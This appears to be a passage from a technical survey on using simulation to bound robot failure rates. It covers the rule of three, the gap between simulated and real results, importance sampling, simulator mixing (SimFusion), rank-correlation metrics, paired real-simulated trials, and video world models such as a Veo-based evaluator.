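Simulation can replace years of driving with computing time, but the number of runs depends on the physics settings. In the dish-rack experiment described earlier, Kurtz and Castro measured how fast the same task ran with different time steps. Suppose a tester has 1,000 machine-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, and each run simulates 60 seconds. At a real-time rate *r*, one run takes 60/*r* seconds to compute, so the budget buys

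$$n = \frac{3{,}600{,}000}{60/r} = 60{,}000\,r$$

If the robot never fails, the rule of three gives these bounds:

| Time step | Real-time rate | Runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10 ms | 180% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | Yes |
| Fixed, 1 ms | 21% | 12,600 | 0.024% | No |
| Variable, tolerance 0.001 | 342% | 205,000 | 0.0015% | No |

The 10 ms setting gives a bound more than eight times tighter than the 1 ms setting, although the simulated utensils rattled and passed through the rack at 10 ms. A safety report that listed only the number of runs and the bound would make the worse test look better. The 10 ms batch could contain 17 failures and still have about the same bound as a 1 ms batch with none.

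Even these small percentages can mean many failures, because robots repeat tasks. If a company's robots performed a million one-minute tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.024% would mean about 240 failures a day, and 0.0015% would mean about 15. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million runs without a failure. On one machine, those runs would take about 27 years with a 1 ms time step and about 20 months with the variable-step method.

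Kurtz and Castro replayed recorded arm movements, so no policy had to compute the robot's actions. The same budget would allow fewer runs of a test that also ran a large policy and rendered images for the robot's cameras.

The variable-step method also takes more computing time on runs with many collisions. If a tester stops every run that exceeds a time limit, the lost runs will tend to be violent ones, like the invalid runs discussed earlier.

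### Why more runs stop helping

The rule of three bounds the failure rate in the simulator. To say anything about the real robot, the tester needs to know how far the simulated results could be from the real ones. One measure is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event *A*:

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \max_A \left|P_{\text{sim}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)\right|$$

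Suppose this distance is at most δ for the outcomes of a run. Failure is one of the possible events, so its real probability can exceed its simulated probability by at most δ. After *n* clean simulated runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure}) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{3}{n} + \delta$$

More runs shrink the first term but leave δ unchanged. With a δ of 1%, the bounds are:

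| Clean runs | Bound for the simulated robot | Bound for the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% |

Going from 10,000 runs to 100,000 takes ten times as much computing and improves the real bound by less than 0.03 percentage points. Extra runs can show how closely a simulator's repeated runs agree, which Chance and colleagues call its precision, but they can't improve its accuracy.

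The formula also changes the comparison between time steps. Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 1% at 10 ms and 0.1% at 1 ms. The 108,000 runs at 10 ms then give a bound of 1.003% for the real robot, while the 12,600 runs at 1 ms give a bound of 0.124%, about eight times lower.

Situations missing from the test set also add to δ. If one real floor in twenty is wet and the simulated floors are all dry, δ could be as large as 5%, even if the simulator reproduces dry floors perfectly. The tester could lower that figure by adding realistic wet floors, but not by adding more runs on dry ones.

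This bound can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that the whole difference between simulation and reality could consist of extra failures. A simulated cup might always come to rest a centimetre from where the real one does without anybody being hurt. Comparing only outcomes that affect the verdict makes δ smaller. But if the only outcomes are "safe" and "failed", δ is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates. When the simulated robot never fails, showing that δ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 real trials without a failure. Those trials would already show that the real failure rate is below 0.1%, so the simulation would add nothing.

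So the tester has to get δ from other evidence, such as earlier robots or measured forces and movements, and needs a reason to think that the match also holds when something goes wrong. The section on how well simulated results predict real ones covers attempts to measure the gap. If δ is as large as the 12.5-point performance gap of the ReSkill programs mentioned earlier, the real bound stays above 12.5% however many runs the tester buys.

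### Varying the parameters at random

Testers often don't know the exact friction, mass or motor strength to expect, so they draw new values from a range for each run. This is a good use of extra runs because a robot that succeeds at only one value of friction will probably fail some of them.

Testing every combination of parameter values takes many more runs with each added parameter. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two robot arms passing a box between them. They tried 48 values for the mass of the box and 48 for the friction between the box and the grippers, which makes 2,304 combinations. A third parameter with 48 values would raise the total to 110,592, and a fourth to about 5.3 million. The 12,600 runs that fit in 1,000 machine-hours at 1 ms would cover the two-parameter grid five times,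 but only about a ninth of the three-parameter grid.

Johansson and colleagues simulated the whole handover only once, with typical values, and picked out the two moments when the grip was closest to slipping and when a motor was closest to its limit. They then recomputed just those moments, one time step each, for all 2,304 combinations. The total was 4,608 time steps, or less than five seconds of simulated time at a 1 ms step.

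The risk of slipping at each contact point is the friction force divided by the most friction available there:

$$\frac{\lambda_T}{\mu\,\lambda_N}$$

A value of 1 means the box is about to slip. The method averages this value over the contact points, giving more weight to those that press harder, and then over all combinations of mass and friction, weighted by their probability. If the final average is below a chosen limit, the robot may go ahead.

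The shortcut assumes that the box's weight doesn't affect its position at the critical moment. A much heavier box might make the arms sag earlier, so the dangerous moment could come at a time the method never checks. Averaging can also hide a serious risk. If the box is certain to slip in 5% of cases and the risk score is 0.2 in the rest, the average is only 0.24. The researchers also assume that the simulator is otherwise accurate and that they know the robot perfectly.

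A tester who draws values at random instead of filling a grid can use the rule of three with any number of parameters, but random draws rarely make several parameters extreme at once. If a robot fails only when five independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it will fail in one run in 100,000 on average. There is an 88% chance that 12,600 runs will miss the failure, and still about a 13% chance that 205,000 runs will.

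Random variation also can't add physics that the model lacks, such as the sudden drop in friction in the conveyor-belt test described earlier. Kurtz and Castro write that simulations formulated purely in discrete steps cannot mathematically distinguish the friction of a resting object from that of a sliding one. If a tester using such an engine draws a new friction coefficient for every run, some boxes will hold and others will slide, but none will hold and then suddenly lose half its friction. The tester could imitate this effect by lowering friction at random moments, but would first have to know that it exists. Similarly, varying mass and friction won't make a simulated glass shatter if the engine treats it as unbreakable.

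### Aiming runs at rare failures

Most random runs of a fairly safe robot are uneventful, so testers look for ways to spend more of them on dangerous situations. Importance sampling does this while still estimating a failure rate. The tester draws situations from a distribution *q* that contains more danger than the real one, *p*, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

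Suppose one floor in 1,000 is wet, and the robot injures someone in 2% of runs on wet floors and never on dry ones. The true failure rate is 0.002%. In 12,600 ordinary runs, the tester would expect about 13 wet floors and would probably see no injuries. If half the simulated floors are wet, the tester gets about 6,300 wet-floor runs and 126 injuries. The tester weights each injury by 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 126 × 0.002 / 12,600, or 0.002%. Ordinary sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to produce as many injuries.

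This works only if the tester knows how common wet floors are. If the true figure is one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low, and nothing in the simulation would show the error. The tester also has to know roughly which conditions cause failures. If the robot also fails in dim light and *q* contains almost no dim rooms, the estimate will probably miss those failures.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Researchers first used it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. A search program controls the disturbances at each moment, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. It learns from earlier runs which disturbances bring the system closer to failure, and prefers those that are more probable. In symbols, it looks for the sequence of disturbances that

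$$\text{maximises } \sum_t \log p(x_t) \quad \text{among sequences that end in failure}$$

A crash that requires a pedestrian to hesitate three times, with a probability of 0.1 each time, has a probability of 0.001. The search favours it over a crash that requires two sensor errors with a probability of 0.01 each, which has a probability of 0.0001. This gives an engineer a plausible accident to study, but not a failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in a crash.

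The rule of three doesn't apply when the search finds no failures, because its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the stated set of scenarios. A hundred thousand runs without a failure may mean that the robot is very safe, or that the search got stuck in the wrong place. The results also depend on the probability the tester assigns to each disturbance, and on which disturbances the search program can control.

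For automated driving, the disturbances can be other cars. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. They discarded the uneventful parts of the training data so that the program learned mainly from critical moments. They then used weights like those above to recover the crash rate in normal traffic, and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The speed-up relies on a model of normal human driving that gives the right probabilities for rare and dangerous manoeuvres, but recorded driving contains few examples of these.

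### Mixing cheap and accurate simulators

Another way to get more runs from a computing budget is to use a fast, simple simulator for most scenarios and save the slow, detailed one for cases where the detail matters. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses the simulator for each scenario. They tested it on two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with its own pair of simulators.

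For Autoware Mini, the accurate simulator was CARLA, which computes laser-sensor readings and the car's motion as a solid body. The simpler simulator gave the driving program the exact position of everything and used a basic formula for steering. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to 4 times faster than the accurate ones.

The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair and recorded whether the verdicts agreed. They then trained a program on the results to predict agreement from a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. SimFusion searches for dangerous scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones found so far. It runs each new scenario in the simulator that needs less computation if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the more accurate simulator otherwise.

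The table gives the average number of failures per search, counting only those the accurate simulator confirmed. "Predicted scores" is an earlier method in which a program estimates how dangerous a scenario is and skips the simulation when the estimate is clear enough.

| Test | Search time (hours) | Cheap simulator only | Accurate simulator only | Predicted scores | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
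| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 3 | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, changing lanes | 6 | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. The search times exclude the later runs that confirmed the failures and the time spent collecting training data, which was 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spreading those 7.4 hours over six searches raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the earlier method's 99 seconds.

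Sorokin and colleagues attribute the improvement to predicting when the simulators will agree, not just to using two of them. Their comparison only partly supports this. SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the simulators at random was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, this implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, more than twice the 16 that the accurate simulator found alone, so most of the gain there seems to have come from mixing the simulators.

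The simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly when the result was safe. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the paper's text, the less accurate simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite. On either reading, the less accurate simulators detected at most about a quarter of the failures that the more accurate ones reported.

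SimFusion therefore misses failures as well. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and ran them in the accurate one. The failure rate was 20% in the pedestrian test and 16% for FrenetiX.

CARLA, the accurate simulator, is only relatively accurate. Sorokin and colleagues ran it with a time step of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. In the pedestrian test, the threshold between passing and failing was 1 metre. They confirmed the failures only in CARLA, not with a real car, so the method can at best reproduce CARLA's results with less computing. The predictions also apply only to the kinds of scenario in the training data, which had between three and ten adjustable settings.

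Mixing simulators helps much less when a tester wants an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose 10,000 random scenarios all pass in the fast simulator, and the tester reruns a random 300 of them in the accurate one. If all 300 pass, the rule of three gives a bound of 1% for the accurate simulator, the same as it would have been without the 10,000 fast runs.

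## How well simulated results predict real ones

Researchers measure how far simulated results differ from real ones by running the same policies in both settings and comparing the scores. Nearly all of these comparisons concern ordinary task success, which the best recent simulators predict fairly well. Few include enough injuries or other rare harms to show whether the simulator predicts those too.

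### Correlation and rank violation

The most common measure is Pearson's correlation. If *N* policies have simulated success rates $x_i$ and real success rates $y_i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between policies' simulated and real scores is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and negative when policies that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

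Developers often want to know only which policy is better. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator gets the order wrong:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbb{1}\{(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\}$$

For each policy, the formula looks at every other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference among them, and then averages over the policies. Confusing two nearly equal policies therefore costs little. Take four invented policies:

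| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 50% |
| C | 65% | 60% |
| D | 40% | 20% |

The correlation is 0.94. The simulator ranks B above C, although C is 10 percentage points better in reality, so B and C each have a violation of 0.10 and the other two have none. The MMRV is the average of these four violations, 0.20 divided by 4, or 0.05.

In this example the simulator also overestimates success by 15 points on average, which neither measure reflects. Suppose three robots injure someone in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated runs, but in 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, both perfect scores, even though every simulated injury rate is a tenth of the real one. A safety claim depends on the rate itself, so a tester should also ask for the average difference between simulated and real scores.

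### Robots that slid along walls

An early comparison found that a popular simulator predicted real success very poorly. Habitat simulates indoor spaces for robots navigating to a given point, and a 2019 competition used it to rank navigation policies. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, checked whether such rankings would hold on a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts, and loaded a 3D scan of each layout into Habitat. Nine policies drove LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, between the same points in the room and in the scans. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

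With the competition's settings, almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Habitat measured the distance travelled as a straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line went through the wall. Training rewarded short routes, so policies learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact, so the shortcut left it stuck.

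Kadian and colleagues tried Habitat with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated results best matched real ones with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. One policy that relied on an ordinary colour camera had a route score of 0.80 with sliding and 0.64 without it, compared with 0.61 on the real robot. Another policy's score fell from 0.80 to 0.44, which was below its real score of 0.58.

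The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than reported, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies on which they measured it. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Removing the movement error also helped, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. But the sliding has a clear physical explanation, and they note that it was common in other simulators, including AI2-THOR, which SafeAgentBench later used for its household hazards. Habitat's route score counted sliding along furniture as efficient driving, although a real robot that did this would be a safety concern.

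*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even worse match for a general-purpose benchmark. Scores on CortexBench, a collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots. Scores in a simulation designed to mirror the real set-up had a correlation of 0.895.

### Rebuilding the real scene

Developers of tests for robot arms have therefore tried to copy the real scene closely. An early example was SIMPLER, a system from 2024. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's developers fitted the simulated robot's motion to measurements and edited images from the real scene into the simulated view, and that the simulator then ranked policies in the same order as real tests. SIMPLER also introduced mean maximum rank violation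 (MMRV), a measure of how badly a simulator misranks policies.

Later systems build the copy from a short video of the robot's workspace. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. PolaRiS (2025) reached an average correlation of 0.9 across six environments and four policies, and 0.81 in the worst environment. When its developers removed textures from the rendered scene, simulated results matched real ones less closely. SimFoundry (2026) reported a correlation of 0.91 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five policies.

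PolaRiS leaves the physical properties of objects at the engine's default values unless the user changes them. To test whether better objects and scenes would improve the match between simulated and real results, Verma and colleagues built two simulated copies of one two-armed robot station. For the default copy, they guessed each object's size from a photograph and gave everything the density of water and a friction coefficient of 0.5. The engine's simplified collision shapes also filled in the hollows of the bowls and mugs. For the improved copy, they worked out sizes from a printed board of known dimensions, had an AI model estimate each object's mass and bounciness from images, and looked up friction in a table by material. They also used a different method to reconstruct the background.

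Two policies attempted five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bottles in a bin. Each policy attempted each task 20 times in each simulated copy and 20 times on the real robot. An outside company ran and graded the real trials.

| Measure | Improved copy | Default copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in score (percentage points) | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Correlation with real scores | 0.90 | 0.51 |

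The reduction in score error is fairly well supported, with a 95% interval of 5 to 17 points. The difference in correlation could be due to chance, because its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.87, which includes zero. When the task was moving a steel cup, one policy scored 3.65 out of 10 on the real robot, 3.75 in the improved simulation and 0.25 in the default one.

The experiment can't show how much the physics contributed, because sizes, shapes, textures and background changed too. Nobody measured the objects' mass or friction, so the result doesn't show what measured values would add. The researchers work for Kaedim, the company whose reconstruction software produced the improved copy, and they built the weaker version it was compared with. They do cite one experiment, by another group, that changed only the physics. Giving a simulated rope a single stiffness instead of values fitted to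 each part raised the MMRV from 0.174 to 0.248.

A high correlation may also depend more on the tasks than on the policies. In the real trials, stacking blocks was much harder than clearing a table for both policies. A hypothetical simulator that gave both policies their average real score on each task would have a correlation of 0.95 with the ten real results, higher than the improved copy's, even though it could never show which policy was better. Only two of the five tasks had a clear winner in the real trials. In both simulated copies, the real winner scored higher than the other policy on one of these tasks and lower on the other task.

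### The case for moving evaluation into simulation

Some developers think simulated results now match real ones well enough for simulation to take over most testing during development. Genesis AI, the company that grew out of the Genesis simulator, argues in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026) that slow real-world testing holds back robotics as much as a shortage of data does. Its typical evaluation covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of runs each, which the company says would take one operator and one robot more than 200 hours but takes less than half an hour in simulation.

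Genesis AI checked its simulator by comparing three of its models on 14 tasks, with 200 runs per task. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.93, and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.017. The models were trained only on real data, a sensible precaution after Habitat, because a policy that has never trained in a simulator can't have learned to exploit its flaws. Engineers can also run the simulator and the real robot side by side and swap one component at a time, such as the camera images, to find where the two diverge.

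The company describes the result as a correlation "at 89%". A correlation of 0.9 means that a straight line through the points accounts for 81% of the variation in average scores, though a reader could easily think that 89% of runs turn out the same way. 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, similarly advertises nearly 90% agreement with real robots for a simulated testing platform that more than 40 teams have used.

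These results support using simulation to choose between versions of a model, where a wrong choice wastes some time. In the long term, Genesis AI still plans to rely on real deployments to reveal unusual cases. Those cases would help recalibrate the simulator, and AI agents would add them to the simulated tasks. Genesis AI's published comparison measures how well the models do their tasks, not how often they cause damage or injury.

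### When simpler physics works better

More detailed physics doesn't always produce a policy that works better in reality. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to navigate buildings, using simulations with two levels of physical detail. In the simple version, the policy chose a velocity once per simulated second and the simulator moved the whole robot to its new position without computing leg movements. In the detailed version, the simulator computed the legs' movements and their contact with the floor 240 times per simulated second.

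The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby. The policy trained in the simple simulator reached its goal on all five routes, while those trained in the detailed one succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time. With only five routes, a perfect record is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The researchers also ran 1,100 simulated tests per policy, and policies trained in the simple simulator did better there too, even when tested with detailed physics.

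Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simple simulator was so fast that policies got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. Second, policies trained with detailed physics adapted to the errors in that physics. One policy for a smaller robot succeeded in 49.8% of runs in the simulator it had trained in, but in 22.3% in another simulator with the same physics engine.

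This result is about training, and it doesn't mean that testers should also prefer simple physics. The real Spot had its manufacturer's walking controller, which handled the legs, and an automatic collision-avoidance system, so the simple simulator could leave out slips and falls. A tester couldn't use that simulator to estimate how often Spot falls over, because the estimate would always be zero.

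### Disagreement between simulators

A tester without a real robot can at least compare several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example in which one lane-keeping program drove the same three-bend, 70-metre road in three simulators. The program stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

MultiSim searches for driving failures by running each test road in two simulators. It favours roads on which the car drifts far from the lane centre in both simulators and by similar amounts. The researchers count a failure as valid if it occurs in all three of the study's simulators, including the one that MultiSim's search did not use. By that standard, about 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% when the search used a single simulator. An earlier method, which searched in each simulator separately and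 then combined the results, reached 65%.

Agreement between simulators helps engineers avoid spending time on faults that exist in only one of them. It is weaker evidence about the real car, because simulators can share the same error. For example, several indoor simulators wrongly let robots slide along walls, so driving into a wall could have seemed a good way to get round a corner in all of them.

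Discarding failures that appear in only one simulator is risky for a safety claim, because that simulator may be the only one that models the relevant physics correctly. In the walking experiment by Le Lidec and colleagues, different contact models gave similar results on flat ground with good grip but different results on bumpy, slippery ground. Testers can use such differences to decide where to run real trials.

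### Correcting the simulation with paired trials

Real trials can also correct a simulated score directly. Badithela and colleagues start with a small number *n* of real trials and repeat each one in simulation with a copy of the same object in the same place. They then run *N* further simulations. If $y_j$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-f_j\right)$$

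The first term is the average score from the further simulations. The second is the average amount by which the real score exceeded the simulated one in the pairs. If the simulated scores are six points too low on average, the second term adds six points.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to pick up various toy kitchen objects and place them on a plate, earning partial credit for a successful grasp. For 60 objects tested in both places, the average score was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation. The further simulations, with up to 700 other objects, averaged 0.174. The corrected score is therefore

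$$0.174 + (0.246 - 0.188) = 0.232$$

The uncertainty also has two parts:

$$\text{variance of } \hat{\mu} \approx \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated scores and $\sigma_{y-f}^2$ the variance of the differences within pairs. More simulation shrinks only the first part. In this experiment the variance of the differences was 0.054, compared with 0.104 for the real scores alone. If the simulated scores have a variance of 0.05, which is an assumption for this example, the usual approximation gives these 90% intervals:

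| Real trials | Further simulations | Interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | ± 6.8 points |
| 60 | 700 | ± 5.1 points |
| 60 | 70,000 | ± 4.9 points |
| 240 | 700 | ± 2.8 points |

A hundred times as much simulation narrows the interval by 0.2 points, while four times as many real trials nearly halve it. Badithela and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second policy, where the benefit levelled off after about 500 further simulations. Their intervals are wider than those in the table because they used a stricter method that guarantees its stated confidence even with few trials. Simulation reduced the number of real trials they needed by 20% to 25%, which is useful for a laboratory with one robot but far less than the hundredfold speed-up that Genesis AI describes.

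The guarantee also requires the paired and additional scenes to come from the same set of situations. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional objects from a separate digital library. The second policy's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction can't remove that difference because it is based only on comparisons between simulation and reality for the paired objects.

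In one of their tests, the simulation didn't help predict real performance. The second policy had an average real score of 0.983 when objects started in three easy positions. Real scores varied little between trials, and that variation had almost no correlation with the simulated scores (−0.05). The differences between paired real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice that of the real scores alone, so including the simulated results would only have added noise. A robot that is nearly ready for sale should also succeed almost every time, so its tests may have the same problem.

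### Sharing real robots

If laboratories can't run enough real trials alone, they could pool their hardware. *RoboArena* relies on a network of evaluators who test policies on their own robots, without a fixed list of tasks or a central laboratory. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) call testing on real robots "indispensable" and describe how to evaluate policies on them at large scale.

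The largest plan is RoboColosseum, which is unrelated to the similarly named Chinese simulation platform. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes it as a project with the AI company Hugging Face that gives researchers access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish every run, including failures. O'Shei thinks the published failures will be more useful than another ranking, because developers rarely see how a robot slips, gets caught or drops something.

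Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes per run. At that rate, 10,000 hours would allow 100,000 runs, or 1,000 for each of 100 policies. By the rule of three, a policy with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. A thousand runs is far more than the 20 to 40 trials that Badithela and colleagues say most studies report, but too few to confirm that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 runs.

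### Whether average success says anything about rare harm

A simulator that predicts how often a robot succeeds probably also provides some evidence about safety, because many harmful failures begin as ordinary ones. For example, a robot that often loses its grip will drop more glasses, and a simulator has to model grip reasonably well to predict either. Comparing average scores in simulation and reality can also expose an error that matters for safety, as it did with Habitat's sliding. A simulator that can't predict how often a robot picks up a cup shouldn't be trusted to estimate how often the robot hurts someone.

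A simulator can predict average success well and still miss a rare danger completely. If the real kitchen robot burns someone in one run in 1,000 and the simulator never shows a burn, the average success rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 7-point average error of the improved copy that Verma and colleagues built, and no correlation computed from such scores would reveal the missing burns.

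The same simulated copy reproduced the robot's failures less accurately than its average scores. Verma and colleagues recorded the stage at which each trial stopped, such as lifting a bottle or getting it into the bin. To match the real pattern, about 42% of the simulated trials would have had to stop at a different stage. Some of this mismatch is chance, since each comparison had only 20 real and 20 simulated trials. But when one policy stacked blocks, the real robot scored zero in 13 of 20 trials, while none of the 40 simulated trials across the two copies scored zero.

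A good average can hide dangerous behaviour. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) sent a Spot robot to look for objects such as fridges and printers on a university floor. It succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in earlier simulated tests, though the figures are only loosely comparable because the buildings, objects and some software settings differed. In two of the real trials, the operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall, and in five others it entered an area the researchers had declared off-limits. When the researchers excluded those seven trials, the gap between simulation and reality shrank from 8.4 to 3.1 percentage points. The exclusion makes the simulator's prediction look better, but it removes the trials that would most concern a safety reviewer.

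Paired trials alone don't solve the problem. If the real failure rate is one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 real trials contain no failures. If the paired simulations contain none either, every difference is zero and the correction changes nothing. But even after 300 agreements, simulated and real results could differ in up to 1% of runs, which is the same obstacle as the gap δ in the earlier bound on real failures.

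A tester can learn much more by comparing simulation and reality under the dangerous conditions themselves. In the earlier example, one floor in 1,000 was wet and the robot injured someone in 2% of runs on wet floors. Three hundred ordinary trials would almost certainly include no injuries, but 300 trials on wet floors, with an instrumented dummy in place of the person, would include about six. The tester could then check whether the simulator predicts roughly the same number and whether the simulated robot falls in the same way. Such a test can support a claim about wet floors even though a high correlation between simulated and real results on dry floors can't. However, testers can run it only if someone has thought of wet floors and they can stage them safely.

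## Video models used in place of physics engines

Some developers generate dangerous scenes as video instead of staging them or building them in a simulator. They use a learned world model, a program trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras usually show after each movement. A policy can act on the predicted images as it would on real ones, without a physics engine. This makes new scenes cheap to produce, including many that the benchmarks described earlier leave out, but it is harder to tell when a result is wrong.

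### How a video model tests a policy

A test usually starts with a photograph of the scene from each of the robot's cameras. The policy receives the photographs and an instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements. The world model predicts the video that would follow, the policy chooses its next movements from the latest frames, and so on until time runs out. A person or an AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, write the prediction step as

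$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta\left(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\; s_{\le t},\; a_{\le t},\; \ell\,\right)$$

The model $M_\theta$ takes the camera images *o*, the robot's state *s* (its joint angles, for example) and the actions *a* up to time *t*, along with the instruction ℓ. It samples the next *H* images from a learned probability distribution, typically by starting from random noise and removing it in steps until clear images remain.

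A video model has no explicit variables for mass, friction or stiffness. When a simulated gripper tries to lift a glass, a physics engine calculates whether friction is strong enough to hold the glass's weight, while a video model shows the glass rising if that is what usually happened in similar recordings.

With a video model, nobody has to build 3D models of the objects or measure their friction. Each frame takes about the same computation whether it shows an empty table or a heap of wet towels, whereas a physics engine slows down when many objects touch. But a video model produces little except pictures, so testers can't look up the force on a hand or the height of a cup above the table to check a safety rule.

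### Google DeepMind's tests with Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Google's Veo 2 video generator trained further on robot recordings. Eight versions of a Gemini policy controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The researchers compared eight-second generated runs, scored by people, with runs on real robots. They carried out more than 1,600 real trials, including those with the altered scenes described below. The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

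The researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the starting photograph. They recreated these scenes on real tables. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, but there were so few conditions that the usual 95% interval includes zero. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, it reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

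Researchers can use the same method to search for unsafe behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard that the robot could recognise only by combining the picture with the instruction. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. When the researchers staged both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

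The generated scenes revealed real faults in the policy, including one involving a person, that many simulated benchmarks could not have revealed. They don't provide a failure rate, because the researchers don't report how many scenes they tried, how many alarms were false or how many dangers the model missed. The video shows that the gripper touched the hand but not how hard, so a tester couldn't check the contact against a force limit.

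### Elephants, tornadoes and snow

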